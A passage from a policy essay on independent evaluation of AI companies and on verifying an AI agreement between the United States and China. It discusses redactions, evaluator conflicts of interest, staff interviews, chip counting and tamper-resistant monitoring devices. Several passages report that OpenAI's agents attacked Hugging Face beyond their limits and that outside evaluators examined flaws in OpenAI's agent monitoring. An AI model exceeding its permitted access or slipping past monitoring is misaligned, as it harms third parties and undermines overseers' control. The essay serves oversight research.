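The Forum would limit redactions to critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and would set a time limit on the process. Anthropic's narrow categories for METR are broadly consistent with those limits on content. OpenAI's right to ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information" is much wider, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. None of the terms reported so far sets a deadline for the company to finish redactions.

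Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it finds a serious problem in one of them, it will have to leave that out of its public report, so the absence of a warning there will not be evidence that those models are safe. Transluce will send the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This meets the Forum's condition that evaluators can speak directly to oversight bodies. The committee may act on the findings, but that won't reassure people who distrust OpenAI's governance.

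Both companies have engaged several evaluators, as the Forum recommends. OpenAI has given each of its evaluators a different focus. Together they can examine more topics than if they all studied the same question, but they are less able to catch one another's mistakes. Apollo and METR will both study misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, so OpenAI could let them compare results where their work overlaps.

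The terms reported so far include no protection from retaliation, such as a promise not to sue or a guarantee that access will continue after an unfavourable report. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, and Apollo calls its pilot a step towards broader access, so Transluce and Apollo both have something to lose by annoying OpenAI now. A company could remove much of this pressure by committing to the next assessment before seeing the results of the current one.

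### Why the companies want limits

The companies worry that an evaluator could carry their secrets to a competitor. METR also works with OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, and Anthropic cites such outside work as its reason for withholding model architecture. The fear is reasonable even if the evaluators are honest, as Iraq's experience with UNSCOM showed. People who know a rival's research methods may find it hard not to use that knowledge when they advise someone else.

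METR has rules meant to limit who sees a company's confidential information. Its embedded team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with the company. For tests of unreleased models in general, METR (2026) describes giving each model an animal codename and letting only the researchers on that evaluation see its output. But METR's *Updates* disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they saw nothing sensitive in either case. Companies still have reason to ask how well a small nonprofit can guard information that rivals and foreign governments would value.

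Reuters reports that, as further precautions, the companies discussed having their employees watch embedded evaluators at work, or forbidding an evaluator to be embedded at two companies at once. Supervision would protect secrets but make it hard for evaluators to interview staff privately. The ban would do less damage to any single evaluation, but few people have the necessary skills, and an evaluator who had worked inside only one company could not compare it directly with another.

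Some findings could be dangerous to publish even without commercial reasons to hide them. In November, in a project separate from its embedded work, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company "redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what caused the acceleration would help others speed up too, and so increase the risks METR was worried about. He also said the information was commercially sensitive, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

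McCandlish's two reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered. An evaluator that has read the redacted passages can help by saying whether they affect its conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model and counted five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought the four intellectual-property labels were appropriate, although one of those passages was only commercially sensitive. It would have added operational security to the public-safety label. It judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

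Readers have to trust METR's judgement here, but they know that something is missing and why. They learned less about an earlier exercise at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each had one researcher inside the company testing how well it monitored its agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't say independently what OpenAI had redacted from it. The new agreements with Apollo and Transluce are better in this respect because both evaluators can say publicly how restrictions affected their conclusions.

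Anthropic also says that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It therefore plans to extend access in three tiers. First-tier evaluators, such as SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the third tier, with access similar to an employee's. New evaluators start in a lower tier and can move up once they have shown that they are competent and can keep secrets.

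Giving evaluators access gradually is sensible when a leak could do permanent damage. But Anthropic alone decides who gets more access, so an evaluator who wants more has a reason to be agreeable. Anthropic could reduce this incentive by publishing the criteria for each tier of access and letting someone outside the company decide whether an evaluator has met them.

### Who pays the evaluators, and whom they know

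Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). It defines an independent evaluator as one that has no stake in the company and doesn't rely on it financially or operationally. Accenture has trouble meeting that test because Anthropic pays it directly for the first phase of its work. Anthropic thinks a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for the evaluations, which would be closer to the central fund in the Gujarat experiment.

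Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a larger concern than the fee. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms, so a report that Claude was unsafe could hurt sales in which Accenture has an interest. This conflicts with the Forum's condition that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. According to NPR, neither company's press release addressed the conflict.

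Accenture's evaluators may be useful to Anthropic as consultants, but a clean report from them should do little to reassure anyone else unless other evaluators confirm it. Accenture's defenders could reply that a large firm can supply more people than a nonprofit, and that its reputation would suffer if it covered up a danger. But Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, and an investment that large gives Accenture more reason to keep the relationship going.

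METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, which avoids the most direct financial conflict of interest. Under that policy, OpenAI would not have paid it for investigating the Hugging Face attack. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough to keep operating if it lost a company's goodwill.

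It would still lose access that money can't easily buy. METR has disclosed that it works with unreleased models and doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses on companies' products. It has acknowledged that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

METR's staff also know many of the people they evaluate. The organisation works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some employees of AI companies. In one report, it disclosed that some people directly involved in the project had close personal relationships with AI company staff. METR has since adopted a policy of weighing possible bias against the skills a project needs. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics say METR isn't truly independent of Anthropic, because both have ties to the AI safety movement.

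Some ties of this kind are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. An evaluator with no such connections might also miss things an insider would notice. METR can keep people off projects that involve their partners or close friends, but it would be hard to exclude everyone who knows someone at Anthropic.

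METR's published work is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR's November report on the pace of development was also awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. If METR is sympathetic to Anthropic, its criticism carries more weight and its favourable reports carry less, as with Kydd's friendly mediators.

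The February review also shows how an evaluator can disclose its dealings with the company. METR (2026) published its original review together with a version updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Each includes an appendix on the review process and how the two versions differ, so readers don't have to guess what happened in private.

### What METR and Redwood saw after the Hugging Face attack

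METR and Redwood also investigated the attack itself, and their inquiry shows how much an outside investigation can depend on the company's cooperation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but according to Reuters the work grew to six days over three visits. They noticed gaps in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and received a much more complete set only on the last visit, after the two planned days had passed.

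OpenAI was dealing with a complicated incident, and METR and Redwood praised the access it eventually provided, so the gaps don't show that it was hiding anything. But an evaluator can notice a gap only if it knows roughly what the records should contain. A company could help by giving evaluators a full index of its records at the start, before deciding which ones they may read. The index would have to come from a system that staff can't easily edit, or it could have the same gaps as the records.

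OpenAI then commented on the draft and redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood said they revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response, but that they stood by their findings and, apart from the redactions, removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced their drafting, editing and redaction decisions.

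METR had no money at stake, but it still had a reason to soften its report, just as a ceasefire monitor has a reason not to name a culprit who could close the roads. Changing a report's tone in response to a company's comments can also affect readers more than removing a minor fact. Evaluators could address this by letting the company correct factual errors and publishing its other comments alongside the report.

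### Whether employees can speak freely

Records don't always show why people made a decision or which concerns they raised in conversation, so evaluators also need to talk to employees. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, while it was negotiating with evaluators. The company said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

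Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. He feared this would let the company cut corners on safety in private. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

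Both accounts may be true, since an employee could break a genuine confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator about a safety problem. Without seeing the messages and the policies, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was enforcing ordinary rules or punishing people for being open. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may say have a strong reason to say less.

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. The Forum's letter also asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff. It protects evaluators from retaliation but doesn't mention protecting the employees who talk to them. A company could fill this gap by telling its staff in writing what they may share and whom to ask if unsure. It could also promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake in an authorised interview.

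Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is more restrictive. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, and Apollo can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer said that managers had ignored a warning from the monitoring system. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of the warning, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

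The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from interviewees' mistakes. It also lets the company keep unwelcome testimony out of the report when there is no other evidence. The report could instead include the engineer's claim anonymously, marked as unconfirmed, next to OpenAI's reply. In a small team, though, colleagues might still guess who had spoken.

### Whom a report has to persuade

In most ceasefires, each side fears that the other will cheat, and both agree to the monitor. When outside evaluators work inside an AI company, only the company agrees to the arrangement. The public bears much of the risk but has no say in the terms. Competitors want to know whether the company is taking shortcuts, and governments may have to decide whether to intervene. Because these groups have different doubts, a report that persuades one may not persuade the others.

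The company knows far more than the evaluator, so it will doubt whether the evaluator has understood the evidence. A report meant to persuade the company should identify the model version and the records behind each finding, so that the company's engineers can repeat the test. It should also explain why the finding isn't an artefact of the test. This version of the report can contain secrets because it can stay inside the company.

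The public can't repeat the tests, so a public report has to show that the evaluator was able to find problems and free to disclose them. It should list what the evaluator asked to see and what the company refused to show. It should also give the number of redactions and the reason for each, and disclose any money, free services or personal ties linking the evaluator to the company. A report that finds no serious problems should also estimate how likely the evaluator would have been to detect one. Few readers will study all of this, but journalists and independent researchers can.

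Disclosure won't satisfy someone who, like Sacks, thinks METR and Anthropic belong to the same movement. A second evaluator with different friends and funders might satisfy them if it saw the same evidence and reached the same conclusion. The two evaluators would work like a balanced panel, except that each should publish separately so that neither can block the other.

Competitors need results they can compare with their own. A company that slows down because its rivals have promised to will want to know how fast they are training new models and with how much computing power. Evaluators would have to measure this the same way at every company. Anthropic regards details of its computing and training as commercially sensitive, so the facts most useful for reassuring a competitor are among those it is least willing to publish. METR's November report said Anthropic was moving twice as fast as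 a year earlier, but the redactions left competitors little way to check why.

A possible solution is for the evaluator to report only a simple answer, such as whether a company stayed below an agreed limit on computing power. A competitor could then confirm that its rival had complied without learning how the rival trains its models. The competitor would still have to trust the evaluator's measurements, though, and it could share the suspicion that METR is too close to Anthropic. An evaluator that all the companies had helped to choose would be more persuasive, provided that no company could dismiss it alone.

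To justify acting against a company that will probably object, a government needs a dated account of what happened, the original records, a finding on whether the company broke its own rules or the law, and a clear statement of how confident the evaluator is. It also needs the passages the company removed from the public version. Under the terms reported so far, Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but none of the five agreements commits a company to giving unredacted findings to a government.

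## Checking AI developers for governments, and governments for each other

A government can make audits compulsory, appoint its own experts or run a public laboratory to test models, rather than rely on AI companies' own agreements with evaluators. Companies have less influence over such monitors, but the monitors answer to a state, which gives other states more reason to doubt them.

### Audit laws, public testers and a voluntary accord

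Illinois has turned to an audit law for AI developers, and California to a registry of auditors. Under an audit law, a company can't go without an outside check, but compulsory audits can still be dishonest, as Gujarat's pollution audits showed.

A registry of auditors doesn't make them independent if developers can pick and pay any firm on the list. Officials could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. They could also require auditors to declare their other business with AI companies. The list might be short, since few people have the skills to do these audits. Even an honest audit may be of little use to a foreign government, because it checks the company against rules that the foreign government didn't write.

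The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. If the documents don't settle whether a provider has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model. It may appoint outside experts to do this, who must be independent of every AI provider, and may request access to the model and its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

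Under these rules a company can't choose its evaluator or withhold the evaluator's pay. But most of the leading developers are American, and the EU has its own AI companies, so an American company might suspect that an unfavourable evaluation was meant to help its European competitors. It might also worry about who will see its source code, even though the Act requires confidentiality. The Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so an evaluation under it can't reassure a foreign government about a secret military model.

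Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, are taxpayer-funded institutes that employ their own testers. Developers generally give them access by voluntary agreement, so a developer can limit what they see or stop cooperating. They can use classified knowledge, for example about weapons, that a private evaluator lacks. But their closeness to government may make a foreign developer fear that its secrets will reach an intelligence service.

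In September 2025 the American centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the result as proof that American AI dominates. The tests may have been sound, but Chinese readers had reason to discount them, because the department responsible for the testing was also promoting American products. A finding by the centre that a Chinese model was safer than its American competitors would have been much more persuasive.

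The White House Accord of September 2026, in which six technology companies endorsed outside evaluation, is weaker than any of these because it is voluntary. It lets each company decide what counts as keeping its word, as OpenAI did when it cited its limited agreements with evaluators. Journalists and investors can hold a company to a public promise, but the penalty *C* in the deterrence model is then only damage to its reputation, which may be small compared with the gain from releasing a model early.

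### What two rival governments would need to check

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, neither would accept the other's domestic audits as proof. They would need checks that work even when a government helps its own companies cheat.

Developers train the most powerful models on thousands of specialised chips that run for months, and this makes the work harder to hide than most software. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, divide the problem into four tasks:

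- Confirm that declared models and their outputs came from the computing work that the developer says produced them.
- Test whether those models have the properties that the agreement requires.
- Account for all the time on the chips in known data centres.
- Make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips spread over many places.

Even perfect verification would show only that both sides had kept the rule. If the agreement capped the computing power used for each model, for example, inspectors could confirm that both sides had stayed below the cap without knowing whether the cap made anyone safer. Baker and colleagues treat whether a rule improves safety as a separate problem that verification can't solve.

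### Counting chips and inspecting sites

The simplest proposal is to send inspectors to data centres to count the chips and install cameras that show whether any are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could do this immediately if they let inspectors in.

Chips could also report their own location. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and several servers can narrow the area further. The host doesn't have to let anyone in or reveal the exact building. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can make another machine answer in its place.

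Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a cheat doesn't need a single conspicuous building. Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors can start counting there. If a factory's records show 1.2 million chips and inspectors can find only 1.1 million, 100,000 are missing, though some may have broken.

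This was easier when China had to buy most of its advanced chips abroad. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as they tried to build their own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese chip factories as well as the foreign ones that have supplied China.

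By limiting sales to China, American export controls keep chips in fewer hands, which makes monitoring easier. But they also make honest declarations harder, because a Chinese company with smuggled chips would have to admit to having them. An agreement might need an amnesty for such chips to avoid starting with a large undeclared stock.

Inspectors who can't visit every site can choose some at random. Suppose a country declares 100 data centres, 5 of which break the rules, and inspectors visit 20. The chance that they miss all five is

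(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 32%

They therefore have about a 68% chance of visiting at least one of the five. They would have to visit 45 sites to raise this to 95%. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Where the violations are | Chance that an inspector recognises a violation on site | Chance that 20 inspections find one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of the 100 declared sites | 100% | 68% |
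| 5 of the 100 declared sites | 50% | 41% |
| 1 of the 100 declared sites | 100% | 20% |
| Undeclared sites only | 100% | 0% |

Repeated inspections help if the violations continue. With a new random sample each quarter, inspectors would have a 99% chance of visiting at least one of the same five sites within a year, but a three-month training run might be over by then.

Inspecting declared sites cannot reveal undeclared ones, and a government that plans to cheat has good reason to use an undeclared site. Suppose a party again starts with a 20% suspicion that its rival is cheating. If any cheating would occur at 5 of the 100 declared sites, 20 clean inspections reduce the suspicion to about 7%. If there is an even chance that a cheating rival would use only undeclared sites, the same inspections reduce the suspicion only to 14%.

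### Checking what the chips have been doing

An inspector can count a data centre's chips without knowing whether they were used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. One proposal is to keep accounts of computing time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its log accounts for 6.8 million, 400,000 are unaccounted for. That is too few for a banned training run that needs 2 million, but five such centres could complete the run by pooling their unaccounted hours.

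A developer could also exaggerate how long its permitted work took. If the work logged as 6.8 million chip-hours needed only 5 million, the centre had 2.2 million hours to spare, enough for the banned run on its own. Inspectors therefore need a good estimate of how efficiently the chips could have done the work.

Inspectors could check a developer's training log by re-running part of the training. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model, along with the code and data used between them. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file when the file is saved, so they can detect later changes. Inspectors then choose a stretch of training at random, repeat it from the snapshot at its start, and check whether the result matches the next snapshot.

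The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to tolerate small discrepancies, which a cheat might be able to exploit. Baker and colleagues also want better tests for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. The checks would have to run in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

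Re-running declared work can show that it was real, but the accounts must also show that the chips had no time left for anything else. Power meters could help show how busy the chips were. They are less reliable for telling permitted work from banned work, because a state could disguise banned work as permitted.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections within the group but only a slow connection to everything outside. The chips could serve customers but would be inefficient at joining a large training run. Inspectors would need to watch the cables but wouldn't need to see any code.

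If the agreement also sets safety standards for models, inspectors have to know that the model they test is the one the developer uses. Some chips can run programs inside a protected area that neither the operator nor the inspector can read. Both sides would approve the test program beforehand, and the chip would confirm which model it was running and release only the score. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. They also noted that the science of evaluation was immature, so a test on the right model could still miss a danger.

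### Trusting a device instead of an inspector

Neither government will want the other's engineers to read its data traffic, so Baker and colleagues suggest that devices both sides have examined could read it instead. The two governments would agree on a design, and each would take apart a random sample of the finished devices. They would seal the rest against tampering and attach them to the cables between chips. Each device would compare the traffic with the declared work and report only whether they matched.

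A related proposal puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed the design and manufacture of suitable network devices as unfinished.

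The inspector's nationality and private loyalties matter less with such a device, because the inspector never sees the secrets. That would have answered part of Iraq's complaint against UNSCOM. But the parties now have to trust the device itself.

Taking a device apart may not reveal a function hidden in a chip, so engineers would need a reliable way to compare a scan of the finished chip with the approved design. Suppose a supplier has altered 10 of 1,000 devices. If the other side takes 100 apart at random, it has about a 65% chance of picking at least one altered device. If its engineers recognise an altered device only 20% of the time, the chance of recognising at least one falls to about 18%.

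Even a device that works as intended can produce misleading reports, because a host might route some traffic around it or feed it a convincing imitation of permitted work. The device reduces the need for inspectors, but people would still have to inspect the wiring and watch for changes. It also needs repairs and software updates, and each one gives both sides a new opportunity to alter it.

Rivals' trust in a device also depends on who makes it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which the company sold in China. Nvidia denied that there were any. American legislators had recently proposed that exported chips should be able to report their location, so the suspicion was understandable, whether or not it was correct. Beijing would have to overcome that suspicion before it relied on features built into American chips.

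A device that can switch off chips is even harder to accept, because a rival might use it to shut down hospitals or factories that depend on those chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That protects the host from sabotage but lets any of them block a justified shutdown. A device that only reports seems a better place to start.

### People who know about a violation

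Interviews and whistleblower channels need little new technology and can uncover violations at places inspectors don't know about. Inspectors can ask several employees the same questions separately and look for contradictions. Employees can report violations through a private channel that covers only the subject of the agreement, which limits the risk of exposing unrelated secrets.

The chance that someone reports a secret project depends greatly on how many people know about it. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87%. If only 20 know, it is 18%. A government could make a report much less likely than these figures imply by choosing loyal staff, and fear of punishment would discourage all of them at once.

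Whistleblowers who report their own government to a rival face prosecution as spies. An agreement could make such reports legal, but sources would have to trust their government to honor it after an embarrassing revelation. Governments could also suspect the monitor of recruiting spies, a suspicion Iran voiced about nuclear inspectors.

Each country can also use its intelligence service to search for hidden sites without the other's permission. But the service usually can't publish its best evidence without exposing its sources, so other countries have trouble checking its accusations. Satellite pictures are easier to share, though a building full of AI chips may look like any other data centre.

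AI systems might eventually take over some of this work. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a model both sides trust could examine secret material and report only its conclusion. They also suggest training models to refuse to help violate international agreements. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a reason not to depend on either idea yet, since OpenAI couldn't keep its own agents within their limits.

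### What is ready and what needs research

The table summarises the two papers' judgements.

| Method | Readiness | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | Ready if governments give access | Undeclared sites and smuggled chips |
| Interviews and whistleblower channels | Simple versions are nearly ready | Loyal or frightened staff |
| National intelligence | Already in use for other agreements | Good concealment; evidence nobody can publish |
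| Limits on connections between chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology | Hidden cables; training methods that need less communication |
| Re-running declared work | Needs research and a data centre both sides trust | False code or data |
| Network devices and power sensors | Need design, manufacture and deliberate attempts to defeat them | Tampering and false inputs |
| Security features inside chips | Some versions are common, but not secure enough against states | Stolen keys and untrusted suppliers |

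Scher and Thiergart conclude that physical access can often substitute for unfinished technology. They think governments could verify many agreements even at short notice, though most of the methods they describe need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical checks could be circumvented until there is substantial progress, but that interviews and whistleblowers could give some assurance sooner. Neither conclusion is based on a trial between hostile states, and Baker and colleagues' paper had not yet been formally peer reviewed.

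Combining several weak methods could make violations much easier to catch. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 78% chance. But a secret project in a hidden building with hand-picked staff might evade site inspections, interviews and network devices for the same reason, and then the combined chance would be much lower.

A party might also refuse a check. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, so that inspectors wouldn't have to prove what the party was hiding. The parties would have to agree beforehand which refusals are legitimate, or one of them could demand access just to manufacture a violation.

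### Who could stand between the United States and China

An international agency is the most familiar model. It could employ its own inspectors, keep the devices and apply one set of rules to everyone. But its members decide who reads its reports, which can cause serious disputes when the readers include a state that has attacked the one under inspection, as Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows. Members would also have to choose a voting rule. If decisions required consensus, either power could block them, while under a two-thirds majority both might fear being outvoted.

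The United States doesn't currently want such an agency. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI and said the United States would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* (2026). China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Washington would object to a monitor based there for the same reason Beijing would object to one based in California.

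Few states have both the skills and the distance from the two powers, the United States and China. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea know the chip industry well, but they are American allies. Singapore has a capable civil service and close ties with both powers, but it depends on American chips, so China could worry that Washington would threaten Singapore's supply. Switzerland has technical universities and long experience as a neutral party, but its officers in Korea sit on a panel that North Korea now ignores. A panel split evenly between each side's friends would risk the deadlocks that earlier ones suffered.

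The two governments could also inspect each other without a third party. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. Each side accepted the inspectors partly because it gained the same access in return. An AI laboratory is harder to open to a rival than a missile factory, because an inspector could leave with a copy of a model.

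A practical arrangement might start with engineers from both countries counting chips together at declared sites. A few specialists from states that both countries accept could attend and keep the original data. When the engineers disagree, the specialists should be able to publish their own reading without waiting for either side's approval. This would leave undeclared sites to intelligence services, and each side could still dismiss the outsiders. But it would require less trust and expose fewer secrets than sending inspectors into the laboratories.

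### Where the official dialogue stands

The talks between Washington and Beijing have so far been about exchanging information. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue.

Later that month, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, both governments promised further talks on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

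On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of these plans would let either country check what the other had done.

The incident channel depends on each government reporting problems it may prefer to hide. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who said that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country.

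In a case like that, the victim may discover the intrusion anyway, so the government responsible has less to gain from silence. A quick message that it was an accident could prevent retaliation, much as a ceasefire monitor's report can, but the recipient would still need a reason to believe it. A dangerous experiment that never left the laboratory would be easier to conceal, and the channel would provide no way to discover it.

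At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne. This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise would be very hard to verify. An officer who approves every target a computer proposes, without time to examine any, is technically involved, and an inspector would have to watch secret operations to learn how much the officer really decided.

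Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left disagreements over AI chips and export controls unresolved. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

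The US and Chinese governments set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposed that the two sides discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. They could compare their domestic rules on this without giving each other access to data centres. If each then wanted proof that the other was enforcing its rules, they would have to decide whose tests to trust and which records to share.
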